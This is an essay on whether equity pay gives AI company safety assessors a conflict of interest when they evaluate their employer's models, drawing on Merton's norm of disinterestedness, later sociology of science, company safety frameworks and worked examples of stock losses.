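# Equity pay and the impartiality of AI safety researchers who assess their employer's models

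## What is the conflict of interest?

Before companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train a large AI model further or sell access to it, their own staff assess how dangerous it is. They test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network, whether it deceives the people supervising it, and whether the company's precautions would hold. Most of these staff also own part of the company, because AI companies pay much of their employees' wages in shares or promises of shares. If they find that a model is too dangerous to release on schedule, the company may lose money, and they may lose money as a result.

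In an in-house assessment, a company judges its own model's dangerous capabilities, alignment (roughly, whether the model does what its makers intend) and safeguards. An assessor is anyone whose judgement contributes to the assessment, from the researcher who runs a test to the person who signs the conclusion.

### How a company assesses its own model

Most of what outsiders know about the procedure comes from the companies' published safety policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies. The policies are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards or stop.

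OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. A model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems with no human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. A finding of Critical is expensive for the company, because it must then halt further development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be.

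The work starts with tests, many of them automatic. For each automatic test, OpenAI sets a score in advance that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to draw out the ability. If the automatic tests leave doubt, staff can do a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a long session in which human experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The automatic results go into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how people interpret them.

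The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. Its members compare the results with the threshold and can conclude that the model has crossed it, that it hasn't, or that they need more evidence. The scores don't settle this. The determination also rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes how far the group trusts the tests. If the model has crossed, staff write a Safeguards Report on the planned precautions, and the group judges whether the remaining risk is small enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a delegate, takes the final decision. A committee of the board can review it, and the board can reverse it. (The chief executive or delegate also appoints the group's members, for a year at a time, and can decide without them.)

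It is currently somewhat unclear who runs the tests at OpenAI. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the original 2023 scheme, describes a Preparedness team that does the technical work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved that team and moved its senior people elsewhere. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement report to the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, also treats the matter as disputed, but on either account the testers are OpenAI employees.

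The procedure is also changing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. By November, OpenAI was describing three stages in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026): research in sealed-off environments, use by its own employees, and release to customers, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. So assessors judge a model several times, sometimes long before the public has heard of it, rather than once on release day.

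Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes Risk Reports on what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, and what the company has done about that risk. The reports also give the company's reasoning on whether the benefits of training or releasing the models justify the risks. Anthropic writes these reports in addition to system cards, which AI companies publish alongside new models to describe their tests and results. Under the October 2024 version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model was safely below a threshold.

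The current version of Anthropic's policy also separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold therefore leads less automatically to action at Anthropic than under OpenAI's 2025 framework, and more depends on how people then weigh risk against benefit. The thresholds also leave room for judgement. One is met if the pace of AI progress doubles and it is "plausible" that automated research accounts for much of the change. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of changes to the policy that ruling out its threshold for AI research, as it then stood, had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like".

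### How equity pay works

Equity is pay that gives an employee part of the company's value. It comes in a few forms. A share is a unit of ownership in the company. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company sets when it grants the option. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to give the employee a share once they meet certain conditions, usually staying at the company long enough.

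Bad news affects options and RSUs differently. If the share price falls from $100 to $90, someone with an RSU loses 10% of its value. Someone with an option to buy at $80 loses half the gain from exercising it, which drops from $20 to $10. Once the price is below $80, the option yields nothing if exercised that day, and a further fall doesn't change that. Two researchers whose grants look the same size may therefore stand to lose quite different amounts from a delay.

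Employees earn their equity over time, which is called vesting, and normally lose whatever has not vested when they leave. American technology companies commonly use a four-year schedule with a one-year "cliff", the first date on which anything vests. On those terms, a researcher granted 4,800 units gets nothing if she leaves after eleven months. She gets 1,200 at twelve months and 100 a month after that. If she leaves after thirty months, she keeps 3,000 and gives up 1,800. She therefore has a financial stake in keeping her job as well as in the share price. A quarrel with management over a test result could put the 1,800 unvested units at risk even if the price never moved.

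Shares in a private company are hard to sell because they have no public market. Employees usually sell theirs through a tender offer, in which the company, or investors it has lined up, buys shares at a set price during a set window. OpenAI recently bought back nearly $7 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $852 billion, ETV Bharat reported. According to ETV Bharat's companion report in Hindi (2026), the purchase was a tender offer and the sellers were employees. Because these windows open only occasionally, a delay just before one may matter more to an employee than the same delay just after.

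When a company lists on a stock exchange, insiders usually can't sell their shares straight away. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains that a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed period after the listing, is meant to stop insiders from dumping their stock. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 with a lock-up that ends in steps. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. From then on, most employees must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead (60 for many of them). Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reported that the seven co-founders cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days.

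Anthropic intends the trading plans to prevent insider dealing, and they probably help. An assessor who sees an alarming result can't sell her shares the next day. But this also means she still owns them while she decides what to write about the result, and she will still own them when investors learn of it.

### Primary and secondary interests

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) distinguished a primary interest from a secondary one. The primary interest is what the professional is there to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The secondary interest is something else the professional stands to gain, such as money. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which judgement about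 the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). Later definitions in medicine mostly refer to a risk of undue influence.

A conflict of interest is a situation, so a judge whose brother is the defendant has one even if she would readily send him to prison, and pointing this out does not accuse her of corruption. The same is true of an AI safety researcher who holds shares in the company whose models she assesses. There is nothing wrong with the secondary interest in itself. People need to earn a living, and Thompson allowed that such an interest may even be a necessary part of professional practice. Rules tend to focus on money because it is easier to see and measure than ambition or loyalty, which can also distort judgement. An assessor with no shares may want to please her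 manager, or may have told her friends that AI will soon kill everyone and not want to be wrong.

Whether a financial interest "unduly" influences a judgment depends on the job. A chief executive deciding whether to release a model can reasonably consider the downsides of delay, and Anthropic's Risk Reports openly weigh benefits against risks. But an assessor judging whether a model can break into hardened systems is answering a question of fact. The share price has no bearing on the answer, so any influence it has on the assessor's judgment is undue.

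### An ambiguous result

Suppose an assessor tests whether a new model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in copies of twenty hardened industrial systems. The model succeeds on four, but in two of those an engineer had to restart the run after it stalled. In three of the sixteen failures, the testing software crashed while the model seemed to be making progress.

The threshold's wording includes "many" systems and "without human intervention". If she doesn't count the two restarted runs as successes, the model succeeded in 2 of 20, or 10%. If she considers a restart trivial and guesses that the three crashed runs would have succeeded, the figure is 7 of 20, or 35%. Both readings are reasonable. Concluding that the model meets the threshold would delay the release by perhaps two months. The company plans a tender offer next month, and she has 1,800 unvested units. She can run more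 tests, and probably should, but someone still has to decide when she has run enough.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, after strong preliminary test results, it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had not classified the model as Critical, but it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, had already reported that the company had treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This practice works against the financial interest because doubt then favours delay. But someone still has to judge whether the evidence rules out the danger, and one public case of caution doesn't show how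 many close calls went the other way.

It isn't obvious that her shares give her a reason to answer no. They would lose value if the company released a model that went on to shut down a power grid, so an owner with a long view might want the tests to be strict. This probably holds for accidents that would happen soon after release and be easy to trace. But the cost of a delay would come soon and is fairly certain, whereas the accident may never happen, or may happen after she has sold. Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, severe harm starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and most of that would fall on people who own no stock in the company.

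### Belief, reporting and trust

Equity could do harm here in more than one way, and people who argue about it often have different ways in mind.

Equity pay might change what the assessor believes. When she looks at the logs, 10% seems to her the more careful reading, and she isn't hiding anything. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest*, a teaching resource for scientists, lists places where bias can enter research: the choice of approach, the evaluation of data that depend on subjective judgement, the choice of statistical methods, and even the reading of an objective measurement. It calls unintentional bias potentially worse than deliberate misconduct, because the biased researcher doesn't know that her behaviour has changed. This claim is argued rather than measured, but it explains why an assessor's sincere assurance that money makes no difference to her is weak evidence.

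Her shares might also change what she reports. She might think the model has crossed the threshold but write that the evidence is inconclusive, put the crashed runs in an appendix, or say nothing when her manager sums up the results more cheerfully than she would have. The report need not contain a false sentence. Her manager, who has shares too, could also soften it without her. In this case, unlike the previous one, somebody knows that the report understates the finding. OpenAI has a policy under which any employee can raise concerns about violations of its framework, which can help someone who knows something and is afraid to say it, but not when the researcher honestly believes the 10% figure.

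The conflict of interest also affects outsiders who have to decide whether to rely on the report. Suppose a researcher read the logs correctly and reported exactly what she thought, and the model really is below the threshold. A regulator or customer still sees a published summary with some passages blacked out by people who would have lost money had the result been different. Honest assessors therefore lose credibility through no fault of their own. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, says that in medicine a conflict of interest can undermine trust in research results even where there is no evidence that the quality of the research has suffered. Spevick goes further and argues that academic researchers may have to turn down otherwise acceptable ties with industry to preserve public trust.

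The distinction affects which evidence is relevant and which remedies would work. An experiment on unconscious bias is evidence about what employees believe, but it is little evidence about whether they dare to speak up. A perfect record of accurate assessments would do much to restore trust, but only if outsiders could check it independently. Paying assessors in cash, as some people propose, would not help an employee whose real fear is dismissal.

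## What did Merton mean by disinterestedness?

Scientists outside AI companies have personal interests too. They want prizes, grants and better jobs, and many would enjoy seeing a rival proved wrong. Yet people still believe much of what they publish. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942) tried to explain why without assuming that scientists are unusually honest.

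Merton wrote during the Second World War, when Nazi Germany was controlling science and using it for its own ends, as Hillmert (2021) points out in *The "Normative Structure" of Social Science*. Merton took the goal of science to be "the extension of certified knowledge" and looked for the rules that serve it. Nobody had written these rules down, so he inferred them from what scientists did, what they wrote about the scientific spirit, and what made them indignant. He arrived at four norms: universalism (scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it), "communism" (findings belong to everyone, so scientists must publish them), disinterestedness, and organised scepticism (scientists should not believe a claim until they have examined the evidence and the logic).

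### Motives and institutions

Merton used "disinterestedness" to mean the norm that scientific institutions should keep personal interests from determining what scientists accept as true. In ordinary speech, a disinterested person has nothing to gain from the outcome, but a chemist who cares only about fame can comply fully with Merton's norm. He wrote that a "distinctive pattern of institutional control of a wide range of motives" distinguishes science, and he thought other writers were mistaken to look for a special motive in scientists, such as a passion for knowledge, idle curiosity or a wish to benefit humanity.

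Merton's evidence was that science had almost no fraud. He saw no good reason to think scientists were more moral than other people, so he looked for the cause in how science works. His evidence is weak because he gave no count, and fraud would also seem rare if scientists seldom looked for it. But the mechanism he proposed is still worth examining.

Scientists publish their findings in a form that others can test because they want credit. Merton held that scientists give up almost all property in their discoveries and keep only a claim to "recognition and esteem", which they can't get for results they don't publish. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English scientist, kept important discoveries to himself. Aldous Huxley called such a man "selfish and anti-social", even though Cavendish had nothing to gain from his silence.

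Other experts then test the claim. They know enough to do it, and some of them are competitors who would be glad to find a mistake. Merton thought this "rigorous policing" might be stricter than in any other field of activity. He admitted that competition could also tempt a scientist to beat her rivals by cheating, but he thought she would have little opportunity, because false claims didn't usually get far. (He allowed that people could still promote themselves through cliques or by publishing a great deal of trivia.)

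The experts who test a scientist's claim also give her credit if it holds up, and she loses her standing with them if they find she fabricated it. An ambitious scientist therefore has much the same reason to get things right as a conscientious one. Scientists also absorb the norm of disinterestedness during their training, so breaking it troubles their conscience.

Merton expected scrutiny by peers to work less well when experts deal with laypeople. A patient usually can't tell whether a diagnosis is right, so a doctor has more opportunity to exploit a patient's ignorance than a physicist has to exploit that of other physicists. The more scientists deal with laypeople, the more incentive they have to evade the norms, and experts abuse their authority when control by qualified peers becomes "ineffectual". He had in mind the doctrines about race and economics that totalitarian governments presented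 as science. An ordinary newspaper reader could not check those doctrines, just as he could not check a report that the universe is expanding.

Merton also noticed that science owes much of its prestige to technology. People see that machines work and conclude that scientists are trustworthy. Others can then use that trust to promote claims that no scientist has tested.

### An assessor with equity

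The assessor described earlier, who tested a model on twenty hardened systems, could reasonably report a success rate of either 10% or 35%. To check her reading, an outsider would need the logs, the testing software, and the version of the model that almost never refuses. Usually only the company has all three. It has a good reason to keep some of them secret, since publishing a successful attack would help people who want to attack real systems, but the secrecy still makes her result harder to check. Companies partly make up for this by letting some outside bodies test models before release.

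Her colleagues can read the logs, and many of them are as well qualified as anyone in the world. They would probably catch a broken test or an arithmetic mistake. But most of them own the same stock. The physicist John Ziman (2000), in *Disinterestedness and objectivity*, accepted that nobody can rid a human mind of its interests. He argued that academic science instead reaches what he called "consensual objectivity" by merging many people's interests in a collective process.

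But this only works if the reviewers' interests differ. Suppose ten reviewers each shift their estimate of the success rate by five percentage points towards the answer they would like. If five of them would like a higher figure and five a lower one, the shifts cancel out. If all ten would gain from a lower figure, the average comes out five points too low. The five points are invented, and the real shift could be much smaller or zero, but adding more reviewers who hold the same stock won't remove whatever shift there is.

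When a safety researcher assesses her employer's models, managers decide whether to promote her and investors decide what her shares are worth. Neither group waits for outside experts to reproduce her results. She may care a great deal about her reputation among safety researchers at universities and other companies, which gives her the kind of reason to be accurate that Merton described. But she can earn that reputation only with work they can see.

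A safety researcher is more likely to be penalized for a false alarm than for clearing a dangerous model. If she raises a false alarm, further tests will probably expose it within weeks, and everyone will know what the delay cost. If she clears a dangerous model, perhaps nobody ever finds out, because no attacker tries to use the dangerous capability or the company's safeguards happen to stop one who does. Even an outsider who found the error might not know whose it was, since companies usually publish these assessments under their own name. Fraud is easier to detect and punish, because colleagues could see from the logs that she had invented test runs, and she would presumably lose her job. There is much less to deter her from sincerely choosing the more convenient of two defensible readings of the results.

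Most of the people who rely on her report, such as customers, ministers and journalists, can't judge it for themselves. In this respect she is more like the doctor than the physicist. Her employer also has the kind of prestige Merton described. Readers may take its models' impressive abilities as a sign that its safety reports are sound, but a company can be very good at building a model and still be wrong about its dangers.

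### Does owning stock breach the norm?

According to Hillmert, disinterestedness means that scientists get no personal advantage from their search for truth except reputation. He also stresses that it is a feature of institutions, not a personal trait. On a strict reading, an institution breaches the norm as soon as it gives its assessors shares, whatever they go on to write. This reading fits what Merton wrote about recognition as the scientist's only property. It also reflects a difference between fame and money. A scientist's fame depends on other experts accepting her claim, so she stands to lose it if they show that she was wrong, whereas an assessor's shares may lose value because she was right.

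The strict reading fits less well with the rest of the essay. Merton expected institutions to control a wide range of motives, and he warned against equating interested action with egoism. He also knew that some scientists had commercial interests. He mentions that Einstein and others had patented their work, some of them to keep it available to the public, and that one writer had urged scientists to promote new businesses. He treats this as a dispute about who owns knowledge and never says that these scientists had broken the norm of disinterestedness.

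Merton's argument seems closer to the view that stock does little harm where checking is strong and a lot where it is weak. Suppose a chemist owns shares in the maker of a new catalyst, and she publishes the full recipe and claims a yield of 90%. Any competent laboratory can try it within a week, and the maker's competitors certainly will. If she exaggerated, they will say so, and her shares will have had almost no effect on what chemists believe. If an assessor holds similar shares in her employer and nobody outside can see her logs, there is much less to stop the shares from affecting which answer is accepted.

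Even strong checking has limits, because outsiders can repeat the experiments a researcher ran but may never hear of the ones she decided not to run. Checking also takes time. Chemists can correct a false yield next year without much damage, but a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then copy) can't get them back if someone later finds an error in the safety assessment.

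The two readings call for different remedies. If the stock itself is the breach, either the company has to stop giving it to assessors or they have to get rid of it. If the problem is stock combined with weak checking, the company could instead show the evidence to people with different interests. On this second reading, though, selling the stock may not be enough. An assessor on a cash salary whose results nobody can check still works outside Merton's mechanism, because she has interests other than money and nobody can notice if they affect her conclusion.

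### The moon scientists

Later sociologists doubted that scientists follow the norms at all. For *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, Ian Mitroff interviewed more than 40 scientists who took part in the Apollo missions. He spoke to each of them four times over three years, generally between missions, and measured how likely they thought various theories about the moon were. He wanted to know whether scientists who had a favourite theory before Apollo 11 would give it up when the data came back.

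His subjects consistently named the same few colleagues as most likely to hang on to their theories until death. Nearly all the subjects laughed at the idea of a dispassionate observer of nature. "The disinterested scientist is a myth," one told him. Another said that no reputable scientist consciously falsifies evidence, but that scientists subconsciously "put less priority" on data that goes against them.

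*Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974) developed this into a theory that each norm has an opposite which scientists also respect, and that science needs both. Gilmore (2023) reproduces the list in *Scientific norms and counter-norms*. The opposite of disinterestedness is "interestedness", which means that close colleagues expect scientists to serve their own special communities. The opposite of communism gives scientists control over their discoveries, so secrecy becomes "a necessary moral act".

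The interviews are good evidence against the idea that scientists are personally impartial, but Merton had not claimed that they were. They also record what scientists said about themselves and each other, and Mitroff granted that many of their arguments for commitment might be rationalisations. Some of his subjects also defended objectivity. The man who called the disinterested scientist a myth added that he thought you could be objective despite strong interests.

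Another scientist said bias could be useful because reaching the right conclusion requires people who will argue for both sides of the evidence. This is a sensible defence of bias, but it depends on people having opposing biases. Scientists who backed rival theories of the moon could look for flaws in each other's arguments. An AI company may well employ both optimists and pessimists about AI, who may argue fiercely, but a delay before the next share sale would cost all of them money.

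Stehr (1978), in *The Ethos of Science Revisited*, recorded Merton's 1976 reply that the moon study had exaggerated the subjective side of science and ignored how it interacts with the objective side. He also pointed to the study's own qualification that the counter-norms appeared to dominate for "ill-structured problems". Lunar science at the time had no theory that most researchers accepted. Researchers who assess dangerous AI likewise have no agreed theory of what a test score implies about a real attack. If the qualification is right, we should expect more partisanship among these assessors than among, say, chemists measuring a boiling point, even if the assessors own no shares.

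### Norms as rhetoric

In *Norms and ideology in science* (1976), the sociologist Michael Mulkay argued that neither list of norms governs science. In his view, a norm governs a group only if the group rewards people for following it. Scientists mostly reward findings they consider good and useful. They can't reward an author for being disinterested, because papers follow an impersonal style that hides how the author behaved.

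His main example was the discovery of pulsars, stars that emit regular radio pulses. When a group at Cambridge published the first paper on them in 1968, competitors accused it of secrecy, delaying publication and releasing too little data. The group's members replied that they had needed time to check their results, that they were entitled to protect a young student's first achievement, and that the press might have misrepresented the discovery. Each side could appeal to a respectable principle, and no agreed rule settled the dispute. Six years later, two of the group received a Nobel Prize, partly for the discovery.

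Mulkay concluded that the norms are a repertoire of phrases that scientists choose from to suit their interests. They tend to present the high-minded ones to lay audiences. Drawing on historical studies, he described how American scientists had told the government that science had its own ethical standards and needed no outside supervision, and had obtained a great deal of public money with unusually little accountability. An AI company could similarly tell a regulator that its assessors are serious scientists with high professional standards. That may be true, but on Mulkay's account the regulator should give the statement little weight, because the company would have reason to make it whether or not it was true.

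This is a strong objection to taking scientists' word that they follow the norms, but a weaker one to Merton's mechanism. If scientists reward findings they can use, anyone who wants the reward has to produce findings that work for other people, whatever she privately thinks of the norms. Stehr added that Mulkay had counted only external rewards and penalties, though people also follow norms they have internalized.

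Scientists can discover an error in published work when they try to build on it, but assessors' work mostly lacks this check. A chemist who relies on someone else's false result may find that his own experiment fails. If an assessor wrongly concludes that a model can't break into a power station's computers, the company releases the model, and for a while nothing shows that she was wrong.

### Science inside companies

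A defender of the AI companies might say that these standards were never meant for them, and Ziman would have agreed that industrial science is different. In a passage quoted in *Post-Academic Science* (2009), he wrote that it contravenes the norms "at almost every point" and described it as proprietary, local, authoritarian, commissioned and expert. All five words fit an in-house assessment. The company owns the results, which concern one particular model. Managers have authority over the researchers, commission their work to inform a decision, and employ them for their skill at solving the managers' problem.

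Ziman thought the industrial pattern now drove university science as much as the older norms did, according to Metapsychology's review of his book *Real Science*. An outside reviewer with a university post may therefore have commercial ties too.

Nobody expects a glue manufacturer's laboratory to be a university, but the manufacturer has a check of its own. If its chemist says the glue will hold and it doesn't, customers return it and the company loses money, so her managers want the truth. That check is weaker for an AI company, since outsiders could bear much of the harm from a bad release. An AI company's assessment of its model also has outside readers who can't test it by trying the product. When the company asks them to accept the assessment as a scientific finding, it is asking for the trust that other scientists earned by letting competitors check their work. Readers can reasonably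 ask for similar checks, or treat the assessment like any company's description of its own product.

### A test for remedies

Djørup and Kappel (2013), in *The norm of disinterestedness in science; a restorative analysis*, reject the widespread view that the norm is obsolete. They argue that its critics interpret it implausibly, and that it still holds on the most natural interpretation, which connects it to reliable research. This is a good answer to the moon study. Even if scientists are passionate and partisan, research can still be more reliable when their institutions keep those passions from deciding the result.

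Everybody wants research to be reliable, but the norm is not trivial on this reading. It identifies personal interest as one cause of unreliability and draws attention to whatever keeps that interest from affecting the accepted result. The dispute about equity also becomes partly a matter of fact, because stock would do no harm to reliability if assessors who held it turned out to be just as accurate as those who didn't.

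We can therefore ask four questions about any proposed remedy. Would people who don't share the company's interest see enough evidence to form their own view before the company acts? Could they report a mistake in the company's favour without being worse off for it? Would an assessor whose alarming result holds up do as well as one whose reassuring result holds up? Would anyone face consequences for wrongly clearing a dangerous model? Requiring assessors to disclose their shareholdings, for instance, wouldn't by itself change any of the answers. Readers would learn that the person who reported 10% had a financial interest in the lower figure, but they still couldn't look at the five disputed runs.

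## How much do safety researchers stand to gain or lose?

An assessor can probably ignore $10,000 of her employer's stock while she reads test logs, but $10 million would be harder to ignore. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed a good deal about what they pay in stock, but the figures cover whole workforces or a few named executives, and none is for safety researchers alone. Some safety staff at Anthropic have written publicly about the equity they receive, but it's unclear whether safety staff get more or less than their colleagues.

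### Anthropic

Anthropic had to disclose its stock pay when it applied to list its shares. At the end of September 2026 it had 5,300 employees, 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion promised as RSUs. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* valued the two pools at $232.5 billion at the listing price of $83, or $43.9 million per employee. At that price the whole company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that staff and others had yet to receive.

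The average is a poor guide to what a typical researcher has. It is calculated before the cost of exercising the options (about $1 million a head) and leaves out shares that employees already own outright. Holdings also differ hugely between people who joined early and people who joined late. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, so more than four in five of the current staff arrived after that. In 2024 the company gave its new chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, options on 14 million shares at $1.30 each, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported. At $83 a share, that grant is worth more than $1.1 billion. The median employee's holding is probably far below $43.9 million, but Anthropic has not disclosed enough about individual holdings to show what it is.

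People who joined late have still done well. A share was worth $17.66 at the end of 2025, so 50,000 shares were worth $883,000. At the listing price, they were worth $4.15 million.

Anthropic recorded much smaller sums in its accounts, with $1.2 billion of stock-based pay for 2025 and $2.2 billion for the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. These accounting costs generally reflect what an award was worth when the company granted it. They left out the RSUs because those could not vest until the listing went ahead. Until November, an assessor with RSUs therefore had a strong financial reason to hope that nothing, including a bad test result, would prevent the listing.

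Employees must still stay at the company to receive much of their equity. At the end of June, they could exercise about half of the outstanding options by value ($50.1 billion of $98.2 billion). Holders of the 1.03 billion RSUs had not completed the required service when the shares began trading. Those RSUs are worth about $85 billion at $83 a share.

Under the staged sale rules, someone with 50,000 vested shares could sell 5,000 on the first day and can sell another 17,500 after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026, probably in late February. She needs a trading plan to sell the other 27,500, and she can write one only in a five-day window around a quarterly report, Mint reported. If she finishes the plan in mid-May and has to wait 60 days, she can start selling under it in mid-July. If the plan sets a minimum price and a delayed release has pushed the shares below it, she might not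 sell then.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose a majority of the board, is meant to consist of "financially disinterested trustees". However, Anthropic pays the employees who assess its models in a way that gives them a financial stake in the company.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has no public share price, and its most detailed recent figures come from its British subsidiary. OpenAI UK had 110 employees in 2025 and recorded £168 million in share-based pay, or about £1.5 million each, on top of salaries averaging £791,000. These figures appear in Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*, which drew on the Guardian's reading of the accounts and also mentioned an earlier company-wide average of about $1.5 million. The British figure is an accounting cost, averaged over a small office that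 may employ unusually many senior researchers. OpenAI's hiring materials mention equity grants, RSUs and options, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*, but don't specify a standard award for all employees.

OpenAI's staff had two chances to sell shares before this year's buyback. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) lists sales of $1.5 billion in November 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion, and $6.6 billion in October 2025, at $500 billion. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out listing in 2026, saying that work on AI safety had to get further first.

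OpenAI is reportedly seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the buyback's valuation of $852 billion would gain up to about $640,000, depending on how much the new shares dilute hers. A worrying assessment could therefore cost her more than usual now, as it could just before a tender offer.

Google DeepMind's employees receive stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company, which still earns most of its money from advertising. As an illustration, if AI models made up a fifth of Alphabet's value and delaying one cut that fifth by 5%, Alphabet's shares would fall by 1%. An assessor with $4.15 million of Alphabet stock would lose $41,500. If she held the same amount of stock in a company that sells only AI, a 5% fall would cost her $207,500. Alphabet was also set to become Anthropic's largest shareholder, so it would recover a little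 of the loss if customers moved to Anthropic during the delay.

A DeepMind assessor can also sell vested shares on the open market and invest the money elsewhere, except when Alphabet bars staff from trading. But investors may come to value Alphabet mainly for its AI, and then the fifth would become a half or more. Her unvested stock still depends on her keeping her job, as it would at OpenAI or Anthropic.

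### What a delay could cost one assessor

In a hypothetical case, an assessor at Anthropic owns 50,000 shares priced at $83 each, worth $4.15 million in total. She reports that a new model may have crossed a capability threshold, the company delays the release, and the share price falls by 5%. She loses $207,500. If she instead holds 50,000 options with an exercise price of $60, she loses the same amount, but that is 18% of the options' value, because they were worth only $1.15 million before the fall.

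| Change in share price | New price | 50,000 shares | 50,000 options at $60, if exercised that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60% | $33.20 | −$2,490,000 (60%) | −$1,150,000 (100%) |
| −5% | $78.85 | −$207,500 (5%) | −$207,500 (18%) |
| −1% | $82.17 | −$41,500 (1%) | −$41,500 (3.6%) |
| 0 | $83.00 | 0 | 0 |
| +5% | $87.15 | +$207,500 (5%) | +$207,500 (18%) |

Most options at Anthropic behave almost exactly like shares. Their average exercise price is $2.91, so a 5% fall in the share price reduces their value by only 5.2%. The $60 options would be more typical of someone who received them when their employer's shares were already expensive.

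Nobody knows whether a 5% fall is realistic. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, it would be a loss of $75 billion. Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter was $16.96 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*, so two months of sales from all its products would be about $11 billion. Lost sales from one late model could hardly justify a 5% fall, so investors would have to conclude something worse, such as that Anthropic had lost its lead to a competitor or that its later models would run into the same trouble.

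A delay could also leave the price unchanged, or raise it if investors saw the delay as a sign of good management. OpenAI's reported target of $1.4 trillion came after Altman had put off the listing on safety grounds, so the delay evidently did not stop the company from seeking a much higher price. This is weak evidence because he delayed a share sale rather than a model, and investors might have offered more without the delay.

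Anthropic's share price has moved by far more than 5% for reasons unrelated to assessors. It fell below its $83 IPO price for the first time on 24 November (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). The next day it fell to $73.85, which the German market report *Anthropic Aktie* attributed mostly to a general drop in technology shares. On 3 December it was about $121. The value of 50,000 shares had risen from $3.7 million to $6.1 million in eight days, a gain more than eleven times the assessor's $207,500.

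The prospect of a delay could still influence an assessor's report, even if the delay would cost her less than her shares gain or lose in an ordinary week. She has some control over the delay but none over technology shares in general, and swings in the market don't reduce what the delay would cost her on average. The swings mostly make it harder for anyone, including her, to work out afterwards what her finding cost.

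In the same example, the researcher's shares could also give her a financial reason to read the tests strictly. Suppose an accident with a model she had wrongly cleared would cut the share price by 60% while she still owned the shares. She would lose $2.49 million, twelve times what the delay would cost her. She would therefore do better financially by delaying the release if she thinks the chance of such an accident is greater than one in twelve, and by clearing the model if she thinks it is smaller. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is dangerous, and a 10% chance that a dangerous model would cause a public accident before she sells. The overall chance of an accident is then 5%, or one in twenty, so she would still do better financially by clearing the model. If the delay would cut the price by only 1%, the break-even chance falls to one in sixty, and she would do better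 by delaying.

Someone holding options with a $60 exercise price can't lose more than $1.15 million, however bad the accident, so her break-even point is about 18%, more than double the shareholder's 8%. A company that wanted its assessors to worry about rare disasters would therefore do better to give them shares than options with a high exercise price.

Losing her job may be a bigger financial worry for her than a fall in the stock price. If 20,000 of her 50,000 shares have not vested and she is dismissed over the report, she gives up $1.66 million, eight times what she would lose from the 5% fall. A one-in-eight chance of dismissal would therefore carry the same expected loss as the fall. Managers could remove most of the risk of dismissal without changing anyone's pay by never punishing an unwelcome finding, provided that staff trust them not to.

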